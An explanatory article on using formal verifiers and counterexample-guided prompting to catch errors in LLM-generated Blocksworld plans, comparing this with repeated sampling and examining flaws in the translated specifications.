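# Susmit Jha on reducing LLM hallucination with formal checking and repeated prompting

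## The 2023 paper and how its prompting loop works

*Dehallucinating Large Language Models Using Formal Methods Guided Iterative Prompting* (2023) is a four-page conference paper about catching errors made by large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, with software that engineers normally use to prove chips and programs correct. The authors proposed a loop in which the model writes an answer, a separate program checks it against a precise statement of what counts as correct, and any error goes back to the model in a new prompt. The loop stops when an answer passes.

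The lead author is Susmit Jha, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. The proceedings from the engineering society IEEE (2023) list five co-authors: Patrick Lincoln, also of SRI; Sumit Kumar Jha, then at the University of Texas at San Antonio; Nathaniel Bastian of the United States Military Academy; Alvaro Velasquez of the University of Colorado Boulder; and Sandeep Neema of Vanderbilt University. The paper ("the ICAA paper" for short) appeared at the IEEE International Conference on Assured Autonomy (ICAA), held in Laurel, Maryland, from 6 to 8 June 2023. The conference's call for papers, CPS-VO's *CFP* (2023), allowed ten pages for regular papers and four for works in progress. Submissions were due on 6 March, about three months after ChatGPT came out. The work was therefore early, and the authors claim only "preliminary experiments" with promising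 results on tasks such as automated planning.

Jha came to language models from program synthesis, which automatically constructs programs from descriptions of what they should do. Jha's home page, *Susmit Jha*, lists a 2011 Berkeley doctorate on the subject and several later papers. INFORMS's speaker biography, *Susmit Jha*, credits this work with influencing FlashFill, the Excel feature that completes a column from a few examples. The ICAA loop adds a language model to an old synthesis technique.

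The abstract of the ICAA paper only outlines that loop. The technical detail below, including the choice of solver, the prompts and the worked example, comes from a fuller account, *Neuro Symbolic Reasoning for Planning* (September 2023), by the same six people and Rickard Ewetz of the University of Central Florida. They call the ICAA paper a "work-in-progress report" and say the new paper extends it. A version of the new paper also went to MILCOM, a military communications conference, as *Counterexample Guided Inductive Synthesis Using Large Language Models and Satisfiability Solving* (2023).

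### Why put a checker outside the model

The authors use "hallucination" to mean a response that is factually wrong or does not fit the context. They call this a nuisance in summarization and question answering, but say it can be catastrophic in planning for an autonomous system, meaning a robot, vehicle or network that acts without a human operator. This is presumably because a person reads a summary before anything happens, whereas a robot may just carry out its plan.

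Calling an unworkable plan a hallucination stretches the everyday sense of the word, since a plan is not a statement of fact. The usage has since become common in robotics. *Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (2024), a survey, defines hallucination broadly enough to include any plausible-looking output that conflicts with the constraints of the task, and for planning it requires each proposed sub-task to be feasible. "Pick up the block at the bottom of the tower" counts as a hallucination under this definition because the action is impossible, even though the sentence is well formed.

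The follow-up paper reviews the remedies for hallucination available in 2023. It argues that scaling, the training of larger models on more data, would not suffice, because a model stores its training data in a compressed and lossy form and sometimes incorrectly retrieves even facts it has seen. It also raises concerns about fine-tuning, which is further training on examples from one domain: nobody knows in advance how many examples a domain needs, continuous retraining is impractical, and the extra training can damage a model's fluency and its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Models can also learn from knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked entities, but somebody has to build, complete and update them. The paper avoids adding an external memory to the model because changes to the architecture can reduce accuracy and make the model harder to scale.

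The arguments about scaling and knowledge graphs concern memory for facts, which the planning problems in the follow-up paper hardly test, because the prompt already contains every fact a planner needs. A model that gets such a problem wrong has failed to work out the consequences of those facts. Another of the authors' arguments fits planning better. A person can phrase the same planning problem in a huge number of ways, and most of the differences don't affect the answer, but earlier work by four of the authors found that LLMs react to such irrelevant changes. A training set or knowledge graph would have to cover all that variation as well as the problem itself. A program that checks the finished plan doesn't have to, because it doesn't process the phrasing.

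Automated reasoning tools give guarantees but need an expert to state the problem in logic, while LLMs accept problems in ordinary English but give no guarantees. Checking a proposed plan is also much faster than searching for one, just as checking a completed sudoku is faster than solving it. So the authors used the LLM to propose plans and automated reasoning to check them.

### Specifications, solvers and blocks

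Formal methods use logic to prove that a system behaves as its designers intended. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct output, written so that a program called a verifier can check outputs against it. When an output fails, a good verifier also returns a counterexample that shows how the output breaks the specification.

The verifier in the follow-up paper is Z3, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. For example, if *x* must be a whole number greater than 3 and less than 5, the solver returns *x* = 4. If *x* must instead be less than 4, it reports that no solution exists. Solvers do the same for practical problems, which have thousands of constraints.

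The authors' test problem was Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research. Blocks sit on a table, singly or in stacks, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time has to rearrange them into a given pattern. The hand has four actions: "pick-up" takes a block from the table, "put-down" puts the held block on the table, "unstack" takes a block off another block, and "stack" places the held block on another. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it.

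The solver works with the conditions for each action. For "pick-up", the block must be clear, on the table and not in the hand before the action. Afterward, it must be in the hand, no longer on the table and no longer clear, and everything else must be unchanged. To check a plan, one can chain such conditions together from the starting position to the goal and use the solver to check whether any sequence of states satisfies them all. If none does, the plan is impossible.

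People wrote these conditions in English, and the language model turned them into code for Z3, a step with its own risks. People also chose the vocabulary for describing a state and supplied the examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), which presents a rival method with no human intervention, counts the ICAA paper among approaches that still have humans in the loop. That seems fair for preparing a problem, but nobody needs to intervene once the prompting loop is running.

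### Counterexample-guided synthesis with a language model in it

The loop is based on counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a technique that Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006 for writing programs. A learner proposes solutions, and a verifier searches for counterexamples, which are inputs where a solution fails. Suppose the task is to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers. The learner first proposes "return the first number", and the verifier finds that this fails on 1 and 2. The next proposal must handle that input, so the learner tries "return the second number", and the verifier finds that this fails on 2 and 1. The learner must now handle both inputs, and proposes "if the first is larger return it, otherwise return the second". The verifier can find no input where this fails, so the process ends after two counterexamples, even though there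 are infinitely many possible inputs.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, gave the general scheme a mathematical form, and the follow-up paper uses their notation. Let *E* be the set of all possible behaviours, which for planning means all the ways the state of the world could evolve. A candidate solution *c* ⊆ *E* is a set of these behaviours. The concept class *C* is the set of candidates under consideration, here the plans that can be built from the permitted actions. The specification Φ ⊆ *C* is the set of correct candidates. It usually has many members, because a problem usually has many correct plans. The learner's task is to find some *c* in Φ, but it can learn about Φ only by querying the verifier.

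In ordinary CEGIS, the learner is a solver or a similar reasoning engine. Jha and colleagues replaced this learner with an LLM and kept the solver as verifier. They expected the LLM to write its plans in a regular format that the verifier could read, to use counterexamples in a prompt as guidance, and to fit many of them in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. At the time, GPT-4 could take in 32,000 tokens (word fragments), and context windows were growing quickly.

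The substitution changes the logic of the method more than the follow-up paper suggests. A solver in the learner's role treats each counterexample as a constraint, so every new proposal agrees with all the counterexamples so far and never repeats a refuted proposal. CEGIS is therefore certain to finish when the concept class is finite, though Jha and Seshia point out that this does not hold for infinite classes. For an LLM, a counterexample is just more text in the prompt. It makes some answers less likely but rules none out, so the model may well return a plan that the verifier has already rejected. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes the counterexamples as "bounding generations away from incorrect solutions", which is too strong; "steer", the verb Jha and his coauthors use, is more accurate.

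After the substitution, a plan still leaves the loop only if the verifier accepts it, regardless of how the model arrived at the plan.

### One round of the loop

The prompt opens with two example problems and their plans. The new problem follows, with its blocks, starting position and goal written in a notation common in planning research. The model replies with a numbered list of actions between a start marker and an end marker, and the verifier checks the list. If the plan fails, the verifier's finding goes into the prompt and the model tries again. If it passes, the loop ends and the user gets the plan and the model's explanation of it in English.

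One of the two solved problems appears in full in the follow-up paper, and its solution is wrong. The task is to take a tower of six blocks, with b1 at the top and b6 at the bottom, and rebuild it in the opposite order. The first ten steps correctly lay all the blocks out on the table. Steps 11 and 12 then put b6 on b5, and step 13 picks up b5, which the rules forbid because b6 is on top of it. A correct plan would build from the bottom, starting by putting b2 on b1. The problem statement also wrongly lists all six blocks in the tower as clear, when only the top one is. If the experiments used the same text in their prompts, the models were learning from a plan that the verifier should reject, which may have lowered their scores. The error could not have made the verifier accept a bad plan, because the verifier does not use the examples.

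Jha and colleagues considered two forms of feedback. The simpler one adds the failed plan to the prompt with the remark that it is not valid. This rules out only that exact sequence of actions and doesn't show where it went wrong. The richer one, prefix feedback, gives only the opening part of the failed plan, up to the point where it becomes impossible, and states that any plan beginning this way is incorrect, which rules out many plans at once.

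It also differs slightly from the classical idea of a counterexample. In the two-number example, the counterexample is an input on which the program fails. A Blocksworld plan has one fixed starting position and no inputs to vary, so the counterexample has to be a part of the plan.

### Six blocks, step by step

The follow-up paper works through one problem with prefix feedback. At the start, b4 sits on b1, which sits on b6; b2 sits on b3; and b5 stands alone. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b5 on b3 and b6 on b4.

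The table shows the model's first plan and the revised plan it produced after one round of feedback. The last column shows the position after each step of the revised plan. Each stack is written from top to bottom, so "b2/b3" means b2 is on b3.

| Step | First plan | Revised plan | Position after the revised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | b4/b1/b6, b2/b3, b5 |
| 1 | unstack b4 b1 | unstack b4 b1 | b1/b6, b2/b3, b5; b4 in hand |
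| 2 | put-down b4 | put-down b4 | b1/b6, b2/b3, b4, b5 |
| 3 | unstack b1 b6 | unstack b1 b6 | b2/b3, b4, b5, b6; b1 in hand |
| 4 | put-down b1 | put-down b1 | b2/b3, b1, b4, b5, b6 |
| 5 | pick-up b2 (not allowed) | unstack b2 b3 | b1, b3, b4, b5, b6; b2 in hand |
| 6 | stack b2 b3 | put-down b2 | all six blocks on the table |
| 7 | pick-up b1 | pick-up b5 | b1, b2, b3, b4, b6; b5 in hand |
| 8 | stack b1 b2 | stack b5 b3 | b5/b3, b1, b2, b4, b6 |
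| 9 | pick-up b5 | pick-up b6 | b5/b3, b1, b2, b4; b6 in hand |
| 10 | stack b5 b3 | stack b6 b4 | b5/b3, b6/b4, b1, b2 |
| 11 | pick-up b6 | pick-up b1 | b5/b3, b6/b4, b2; b1 in hand |
| 12 | stack b6 b4 | stack b1 b2 | b5/b3, b6/b4, b1/b2 |

The first four steps are the same in both plans and are valid. Step 5 of the first plan is to pick up b2, but "pick-up" works only on a block that is on the table, and b2 is on b3. The solver identifies the sequence of the first five steps as impossible, and the new prompt lists those steps with the statement that any plan beginning with them is incorrect.

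With six blocks, one can write 72 different actions (six each of "pick-up" and "put-down", thirty each of "stack" and "unstack"). Banning the prefix therefore excludes about ten trillion twelve-step sequences, while banning only the failed plan would exclude one. That number overstates the benefit, since nearly all of those sequences are nonsense that no model would produce. It probably matters more that the prefix ends exactly at the bad step. The prompt still doesn't explain why the step is bad, so the model has to work out for itself that b2 is not on the table.

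Correcting step 5 alone would not have fixed the first plan. Even if the hand had properly unstacked b2 from b3, step 6 puts b2 back on b3, so b5 cannot go there in step 10. The feedback did not mention this second fault, but the revised plan avoids both. It puts b2 on the table, which frees b3 for b5, and leaves b1 until last. After step 12 the three pairs in the goal are in place and the verifier accepts the plan. One example cannot show whether the hint produced the repair or a second attempt would have succeeded anyway.

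The accepted plan takes twelve steps, but the goal can be reached in ten. The hand can move b2 and then b4 to the table, carry b1 directly from b6 to b2 without setting it down, and then put b6 on b4 and b5 on b3. The specification required only that every action be legal and that the goal hold at the end, and the twelve-step plan meets both requirements.

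## Whether the feedback corrects the model or the verifier only filters its guesses

The best design for such a system depends on whether repairs like the one in the six-block example come from the feedback or from lucky guesses. If the feedback produces them, verifiers that explain failures well are worth writing. Otherwise, an accept-or-reject check is enough, and one can ask the model the same question until an answer passes.

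### The 2023 experiments

Jha and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the older Davinci, Curie, Babbage and Ada. They gave each model 20 random Blocksworld problems with three blocks. GPT-4 did best, solving 19. They then gave larger problems to GPT-4 and the runner-up, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They write that GPT-4 solved only 2 of 20 problems "with 10 blocks", but in the previous sentence they list the sizes as 3, 4, 5 and 6. The 10 is probably a slip for 6, although they may have run a larger size and left it off the list.

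Jha and his coauthors do not say whether the loop was running when GPT-4 got these scores. It probably wasn't. They describe the loop as continuing until the verifier accepts a plan, so a running loop would have left no failures to count unless they capped the number of rounds, and they mention no cap. They also turn to "how LLMs are improved by adding verification in the loop" only after giving the scores. If the loop wasn't running, GPT-4 solved 19 of the 20 three-block problems unaided, and the loop had one left to fix.

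The evidence for the loop is the number of rounds that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to reach a correct plan, on 20 problems of each size from three to six blocks. These counts cannot show whether the feedback corrected the model, because repeated guessing also succeeds after some number of rounds. Suppose a model ignores all feedback and each try succeeds independently with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and the average wait is 1/0.3, a little over three tries. Such a model would usually reach a correct plan within a few rounds, which is also the result one would hope for if the feedback worked.

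Distinguishing correction from filtering would require a repeated-sampling control group that uses the same model, verifier and number of tries, but the original prompt every time. Jha and colleagues did not run this control or report how their two forms of feedback compare.

### What a counterexample can contribute

The authors' explanation is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without further training. Machine learning commonly uses only examples of correct behavior, but a verifier can also supply incorrect ones. A bad prefix rules out every response that begins with it. The authors expect the accumulating counterexamples to eventually lead the model to a correct answer.

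The 97% figure also assumes that every try has the same chance of success. But a model may misread a problem the same way every time, for example by treating a block as on the table when it sits on another block. A hundred fresh tries may then all fail. A counterexample, unlike a fresh try, addresses the mistake the model has just made.

Ruling out a class of answers narrows the search very little. With 72 possible actions at each step, the ten trillion sequences that the prefix excludes in the six-block example are only one in 72^5, or one in 1.9 billion, of all twelve-step sequences. None of them could have been a solution, since they all contain the illegal fifth step. If the model keeps its first four steps, it still has 71 other choices for the fifth, only five of them legal. The model therefore can't find the plan by exclusion alone and has to generalize from the feedback or guess well.

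### Tests that take the feedback away

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran the experiments that come closest to settling this question. Their first result favored feedback. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues first tested GPT-4 alone on 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and it solved 206. They then used VAL, a standard plan checker, to point out its errors on 50 of the problems it had failed. GPT-4 solved 41 of them within 15 rounds, after 3.7 rounds on average. It also solved 35 of 50 failed problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, but only 5 of 50 in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules as Blocksworld but misleading names, such as "attack" for "pick-up".

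Jha and his colleagues ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, which makes its answers more or less deterministic. Repeating the same prompt would probably have produced the same failed plan, so the feedback achieved more than that. However, repeated sampling normally uses a higher temperature to get varied answers, and the experiment didn't compare the feedback with sampling of that kind. Any change to the prompt, informative or not, might have led GPT-4 to a different answer.

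Later that year, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, varied the amount of detail in the feedback. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems when VAL reported only that a plan was invalid, 43 when it also named the first error, and 43 when it listed every error. They concluded that detail makes little difference. The six-problem gap could well be chance, but 50 problems are too few to rule out a real difference.

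Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, added the missing control using graph coloring, a puzzle in which one colors the points of a network so that no two linked points share a color. GPT-4 colored 16 of 100 small networks correctly on one try. With a reliable verifier and up to 15 rounds of feedback, it colored nearly 40 correctly, and it made little difference whether the feedback was "try again", the first error or a full list of errors. When the researchers instead drew 15 separate answers and counted a network as solved if any of them was correct, GPT-4 also solved 40.

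When the verifier pointed out one wrong link, GPT-4's next answer fixed it 94% of the time. But by the researchers' measure, GPT-4 complied just as often when they told it that a correct link was wrong. Following the feedback didn't bring it any closer to a correct coloring, presumably because changing the color of one point to fix a link often breaks another.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) provide the fullest test in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*. They argue that the gains come largely from "having enough guesses and a sound verifier", meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, and they see the LLM mainly as a source of ideas. They were answering claims that LLMs can improve their work by criticizing it themselves, and they do not cite Jha and colleagues, but their argument also applies to the ICAA loop.

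They gave GPT-4 100 problems from each of four tasks: graph coloring, Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld and Game of 24. In Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers; for 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 6 × 4 × 1 × 1. The feedback conditions allowed up to 15 rounds and kept all earlier attempts in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Condition | Game of 24 | Graph coloring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
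|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticizes its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Verifier: "wrong" only | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifier: first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verifier: all errors | not run | 34 | 83 | 6 |
| 15 fresh tries, verifier picks | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 fresh tries, verifier picks | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

An outside verifier is clearly needed. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, which explains why self-criticism did worse than a single try on that task. Extra guesses also help little without a reliable way to choose among them. Taking the most common of 15 answers solved 42% of the Blocksworld problems, hardly more than one try, while using the verifier to choose solved 68%.

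On graph coloring and Game of 24, the content of the feedback seems to add little or nothing. Starting fresh on each try also takes less compute, because the prompt doesn't grow with every failure. Additional fresh tries keep helping, and 150 of them raised the Game of 24 score to 70%.

In Stechly and colleagues' tests on Blocksworld, the task that Jha and colleagues used, however, naming the first error raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% when the model was told only that its answer was wrong and 72% when it made 25 fresh attempts. With 100 problems, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. These results contradict Stechly and colleagues' own statement that there is "very little difference" between the levels of feedback.

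Guessing also falls short here because GPT-4 evidently kept failing on some problems however often it tried, as the argument about misreadings would predict. If it had a 40% chance on every try at every problem, 15 tries would solve 99.95% of them. In these results, 15 tries actually solved 68%, and ten more added only four percentage points. First-error feedback solved at least 15 problems that 25 fresh tries did not. Many more tries might have closed the gap, but the slow gain from 15 to 25 makes that doubtful.

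One likely reason the same kind of feedback helps with blocks and not with colors is that a Blocksworld error tends to show how to fix it. If the hand can't pick up b2 because b2 is on b3, it should unstack b2 first. Learning that an expression comes to 15 instead of 24 gives much less idea of what to try next.

Mystery Blocksworld renames the terms of ordinary Blocksworld but keeps its logic, so a solver in the learner's role would use counterexamples equally well in both. Yet with first-error feedback, GPT-4 solved 8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, about as many as with 15 fresh tries. It seems to have combined the hints with what it already knew about stacking blocks, which it couldn't do without the familiar words. So the feedback did correct the model in ordinary Blocksworld, but not in the way that counterexamples guide a solver.

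The 87% figure does not directly apply to the ICAA loop. VAL names the illegal action and the condition it violates, for example that the block must be on the table, while prefix feedback ends at the illegal action and gives no reason. The simpler feedback in the follow-up paper only marks the failed plan as invalid. This is close to the "wrong" feedback, which did no better than fresh tries. Prefix feedback may be anywhere between VAL's feedback and "wrong" in effectiveness, but the Arizona State experiments did not test it.

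### Counterexamples in proof repair

By 2026, researchers were testing counterexample feedback on a harder problem, repairing proofs about computer programs. Both studies below use Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Verus needs hints from the programmer, such as invariants, which are statements that hold on every pass through a loop. An LLM can write these hints, but when a proof fails, Verus may report only that an invariant does not hold, without giving an example where it fails.

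*EXVERUS* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave the LLM such cases, but they were hard to get. For one short function that finds the largest number in a list, Verus produced a 7,083-line query, and the solver returned "unknown" with a 3,130-line log. The researchers therefore had the LLM write a smaller query about the same failure and ran the solver on that. In Blocksworld the verifier can find the bad step by following the plan, so this difficulty did not arise in the follow-up paper.

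The benefit was uneven. On one set of 67 problems, counterexamples raised DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate from 73% to 88%. On a set of 146, they raised its rate from 60% to 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 84% to 85%. On a third set, of 28 hard problems, Sonnet solved one fewer with counterexamples than without. The prompts with counterexamples also contained detailed advice on repairing proofs, so the gains may not be due to the counterexamples. The complete EXVERUS system did better, but it generates five candidate repairs per round and keeps the most promising. Because the study has no repeated-sampling control, it can't separate the effect of better feedback from that of more guesses.

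Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, isolated the effect of the feedback's content more cleanly. They asked three LLMs to repair 118 failed proofs, keeping the program and error message the same and changing only the diagnosis. With an ordinary written diagnosis, Sonnet 4.5 repaired 31.4% of the proofs. With counterexamples from a model trained to produce useful ones, it repaired 39.0%, or nine more proofs. DeepSeek-V4 also repaired nine more, and Qwen3-Coder two more. Because only the diagnosis changed, extra guesses can't explain these gains.

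The quality of the counterexamples mattered more than their form. An earlier version of the diagnosing model had learned the format but had not yet been trained on whether its counterexamples led to successful repairs. With its help, Sonnet repaired only one more proof than with the written diagnosis. Unlike the counterexamples in the ICAA loop, all of these came from a language model and were not guaranteed to be correct. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a good explanation of a failure helps an LLM, but not that the explanation has to come from a formal tool.

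Sun and colleagues also measured how their system improves with more computation. On 63 problems, 32 independent attempts of up to ten rounds each solved 79%, while a single attempt of up to 32 rounds solved 70%. This doesn't show whether fresh starts work better than one long conversation, because the independent attempts were allowed ten times as many rounds in total.

### What better planners leave for the loop

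GPT-4's scores from 2023 are a poor guide to how much correction a planner now needs. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) tested Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on 80 Blocksworld problems with five or six blocks, in which something changes partway through and the model must replan. It solved 1 when answering at once and 30 when it could reason at length first. Larger models may do far better, so this result doesn't measure the best unaided planning in 2026, but it shows how much of the improvement can come from reasoning before the first answer, without a verifier.

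Salas then used the verifier VAL to select training data from the model's guesses. The model made up to eight independent attempts at each of 32 practice problems, and VAL picked out the first correct plan, if there was one. This produced 24 plans, and Salas fine-tuned the same model on them. Afterward it solved 57 of the 80 test problems without reasoning at length. Models from eight further training runs solved between 45 and 70. The model never saw an error message, so filtered guesses can correct a model if it is trained on them. Jha and colleagues had objected to fine-tuning partly because nobody knows how many examples a domain needs, but 24 were enough for this one narrow task.

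The verifier's contribution to that training is less clear. In a first comparison, a model trained on plans that VAL chose solved 102 of 160 problems, against 69 for one trained on plans that Qwen itself chose. The advantage was not reliable over eight further pairs of training runs, and in one pair it clearly reversed.

As models get better at planning, more of their first answers will pass, leaving the loop fewer to correct. The remaining failures are likely to include more problems on which a model errs consistently, where trying again helps least and a good explanation can help most. The results of Yang and colleagues fit this pattern, though only for their complete system, which includes extra guesses. The system added five percentage points on the set of 146 problems, where Sonnet 4.5 already solved 84% using plain error messages, and twelve on a harder set, where Sonnet solved 29%.

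## What a passed check guarantees for an autonomous system

A planner that is right 95% of the time still gives a robot a bad plan about once in twenty requests, and nobody knows in advance which one. The verifier should stop that plan, whether or not its feedback helps the model. Jha and colleagues do not set out their case for reliability step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. People can state precisely what counts as a correct plan.
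2. Checking one plan costs far less than finding one.
3. The verifier is sound, meaning that it never accepts a plan that violates the specification.
4. The system executes only plans that the verifier has accepted.

In the notation of the follow-up paper, a sound verifier accepts a plan *c* only if *c* ∈ Φ, the set of plans that satisfy the specification. If a system executes only accepted plans, then no plan it executes violates the specification, however unreliable the model is. The same would be true if a program wrote plans at random, though the robot would wait much longer for an accepted plan.

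A sound verifier could make a large difference. A chart by Jha and colleagues shows that GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 problems with three blocks, 11 with four, 11 with five, 9 with six and 2 with ten. A robot that trusted GPT-4 on the ten-block problems would have had a correct plan for only 2 of them. With a sound verifier, it would have executed no wrong plans.

The premise about computing effort matters in practice but does not affect the logic. With six blocks, there are about 2 × 10^22 possible sequences of twelve Blocksworld actions, but checking one takes only twelve steps. Solvers are not always this quick. The rules in the follow-up paper refer to "all other blocks", and according to Microsoft's guide to Z3, no procedure can decide every formula of this general kind, so Z3 may give no answer. A cautious system treats a missing answer as a rejection. In Blocksworld, writing out the rule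 for each block separately avoids the problem.

The argument leaves open whether the loop ever ends, whether the specification is right, and whether the world behaves as specified.

### Why the loop may never end

The guarantee holds even if the loop runs forever, because the robot then receives no plan and so cannot execute a bad one. Ordinary CEGIS never repeats a rejected candidate, so it needs at most *N* rounds for *N* candidates. An LLM can repeat a rejected plan, so the loop has no such limit, even when the length of plans is limited.

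The loop also cannot detect that a task is impossible, whereas ordinary CEGIS can when it runs out of candidates. If someone asks for b1 on b2 and b2 on b1, the loop will keep rejecting plans until somebody stops it. The authors' charts of rounds per problem only go up to ten, and they do not say whether they stopped the loop there.

A weaker guarantee is probabilistic. If the model has at least some fixed chance δ > 0 of success in every round, whatever happened before, then the loop ends with probability 1 and takes at most 1/δ rounds on average. Without such a minimum, the loop may never end. Suppose the chance of success falls from 1/4 in the first round to 1/9, 1/16 and so on, perhaps because failed plans clutter the prompt. The probability of never succeeding is then (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2.

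In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) derived the expected number of attempts for a related system, in which an LLM writes software and a verifier checks it. The process has four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and getting the solver to prove the result. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the stage is repeated until it does. Each stage therefore takes 1/δ attempts on average, and all four take 4/δ, which is 8 attempts if δ is 0.5 and 40 if it is 0.1.

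This calculation assumes that δ is the same at every stage, never changes and does not depend on earlier attempts. Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials that closely match the formula, with an average of 39.9 attempts at δ = 0.1, but none used a language model. Instead, a program drew random waiting times from the distribution that the theorem assumes. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but provide no evidence about LLMs. The researchers leave tests with real models to future work.

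They also give a formula for setting time limits, and it is wrong even on their own assumptions. They bound the probability of needing more than *k* attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)^*k*, which leaves out the many ways of spreading the failures over four stages. At δ = 0.5, fewer than 1% of runs should need more than ten attempts according to the formula. The correct figure is 17%, the probability of getting fewer than four successes in ten coin tosses.

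The ICAA loop has one stage, so the corresponding average number of rounds would be 1/δ, but the assumptions fit it badly. GPT-4's success rate fell sharply as the problems grew, so no single δ describes it, and using an average δ makes the estimate too optimistic. If half the problems have δ = 0.5 and the other half δ = 0.01, the average δ of 0.255 gives an estimate of about four rounds, while the true mean is 51. The assumption that attempts don't depend on history fits even worse, because a counterexample is meant to change the next attempt. If the assumption held, the loop would be no better than repeated sampling.

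An autonomous system therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit. A robot arm may only need to stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its designers would need a fallback plan that they had checked beforehand.

### What the translated rules say

Because the LLM also translates the English rules into constraints for the solver Z3, Jha and colleagues conclude that non-experts can describe their problems in ordinary language and get "provably correct solutions". But Z3 can prove only that a plan satisfies the translated constraints. If the English description omits a rule or the translation changes one, a plan can pass the check and still break the rule the user intended.

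The appendix of the follow-up paper prints the English rules and GPT-4's translations. The English rules are more technical than a non-expert would probably write, since they refer to states s1 and s2 and spell out which facts must stay the same between them. Even so, the rule for "pick-up" fails to require that the hand be empty. If the hand holds b1 and b2 sits clear on the table, picking up b2 meets every condition in the rule, and the hand ends up holding both blocks, which the puzzle forbids.

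GPT-4's translation has a different fault. The English requires the facts about all *other* blocks to stay the same. In logic, this should read "for every block *x*, if *x* is not the moved block, then its facts stay the same". GPT-4 wrote "for every block *x*, its facts stay the same" and put the condition "*x* is not the moved block" in an argument called "patterns". According to Microsoft's guide, a pattern guides the solver's search by indicating when to apply a general rule to a particular object. It does not restrict which objects the rule covers.

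The rule therefore also applies to the moved block. That block must be on the table before the action, off the table afterward, and in the same place both times. No state satisfies all three conditions, so no pick-up can pass. Z3 may even reject the line before checking these conditions, because the guide implies that patterns should avoid built-in symbols such as "≠".

The rules for the other actions have faults too:

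| Action | English rule | GPT-4's translation |
|---|---|---|
| pick-up | Does not require an empty hand | Requires the block to leave the table and stay on it |
| put-down | As printed, does not require the block to be in the hand first | Adds that requirement, but also states that no block is the moved block, which is always false |
| stack | Allows the hand to stack a block straight from the table; leaves some facts about other blocks open | Follows the English, including its faults |
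| unstack | Allows the hand to move a block straight to the table; leaves some facts about other blocks open | Forbids any change to either block's place or to whether it is clear |

The most dangerous fault is that the "stack" rule leaves some facts undetermined, which can let a plan pass without reaching its goal. When b1 goes onto b3, no other fact about which block is on which should change. But the English rule fixes these facts only for pairs in which the upper block is not b1 and the lower block is not b3, so it doesn't determine whether b5 is on b3 afterward. Suppose b1, b3 and b5 are all on the table and the goal is b5 on b3. A plan that puts b1 on b3 is wrong, but the solver looks for any sequence of states that satisfies the rules, so it can make "b5 is on b3" true. The verifier would then accept the plan unless another rule said that only one block can sit directly on another,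 and the appendix prints no such rule.

The authors probably ran different code from what the appendix prints. The accepted plan in their six-block example contains three pick-ups, which the printed code would reject. The solver also located the fault in the first plan at step 5, but the printed "unstack" code would have failed at step 1. The appendix therefore shows how easily errors enter in the translation step, even in a puzzle with four actions and rules written by experts, but not that the reported results are wrong.

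The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to notice. Code that rejects every pick-up fails on the first correct plan, so a single test reveals it. Until it is fixed, it wastes rounds by sending the model false error reports about valid steps, but it never lets a bad plan through. A missing condition doesn't affect the checking of correct plans, so finding it requires testing plans that *should* fail, such as picking up two blocks in a row.

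### Reviewing the specification

Defenders of the method can answer that a specification is short and people need to review it only once. Blocksworld has four action rules, which stay the same for every arrangement of blocks. Someone could correct them in an afternoon, test them on known good and bad plans, and then use them for thousands of problems. This seems right, and it makes the guarantee much stronger than the appendix suggests. But it means the method still needs an expert at least once for each new domain. The goal also changes with every problem, so a mistake in stating it can go undetected even when the action rules are perfect.

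Tools can help users with some of this review. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning assistant that translates a user's rules into formal logic, then back into English, and asks the user whether they are right. A model checker, a program that tests whether every possible behavior of a system obeys a rule, then checks the LLM's plans. A study with twelve users found improvements in perceived quality, usability and satisfaction. These results are encouraging for a product, but they don't measure how often people catch a wrong rule.

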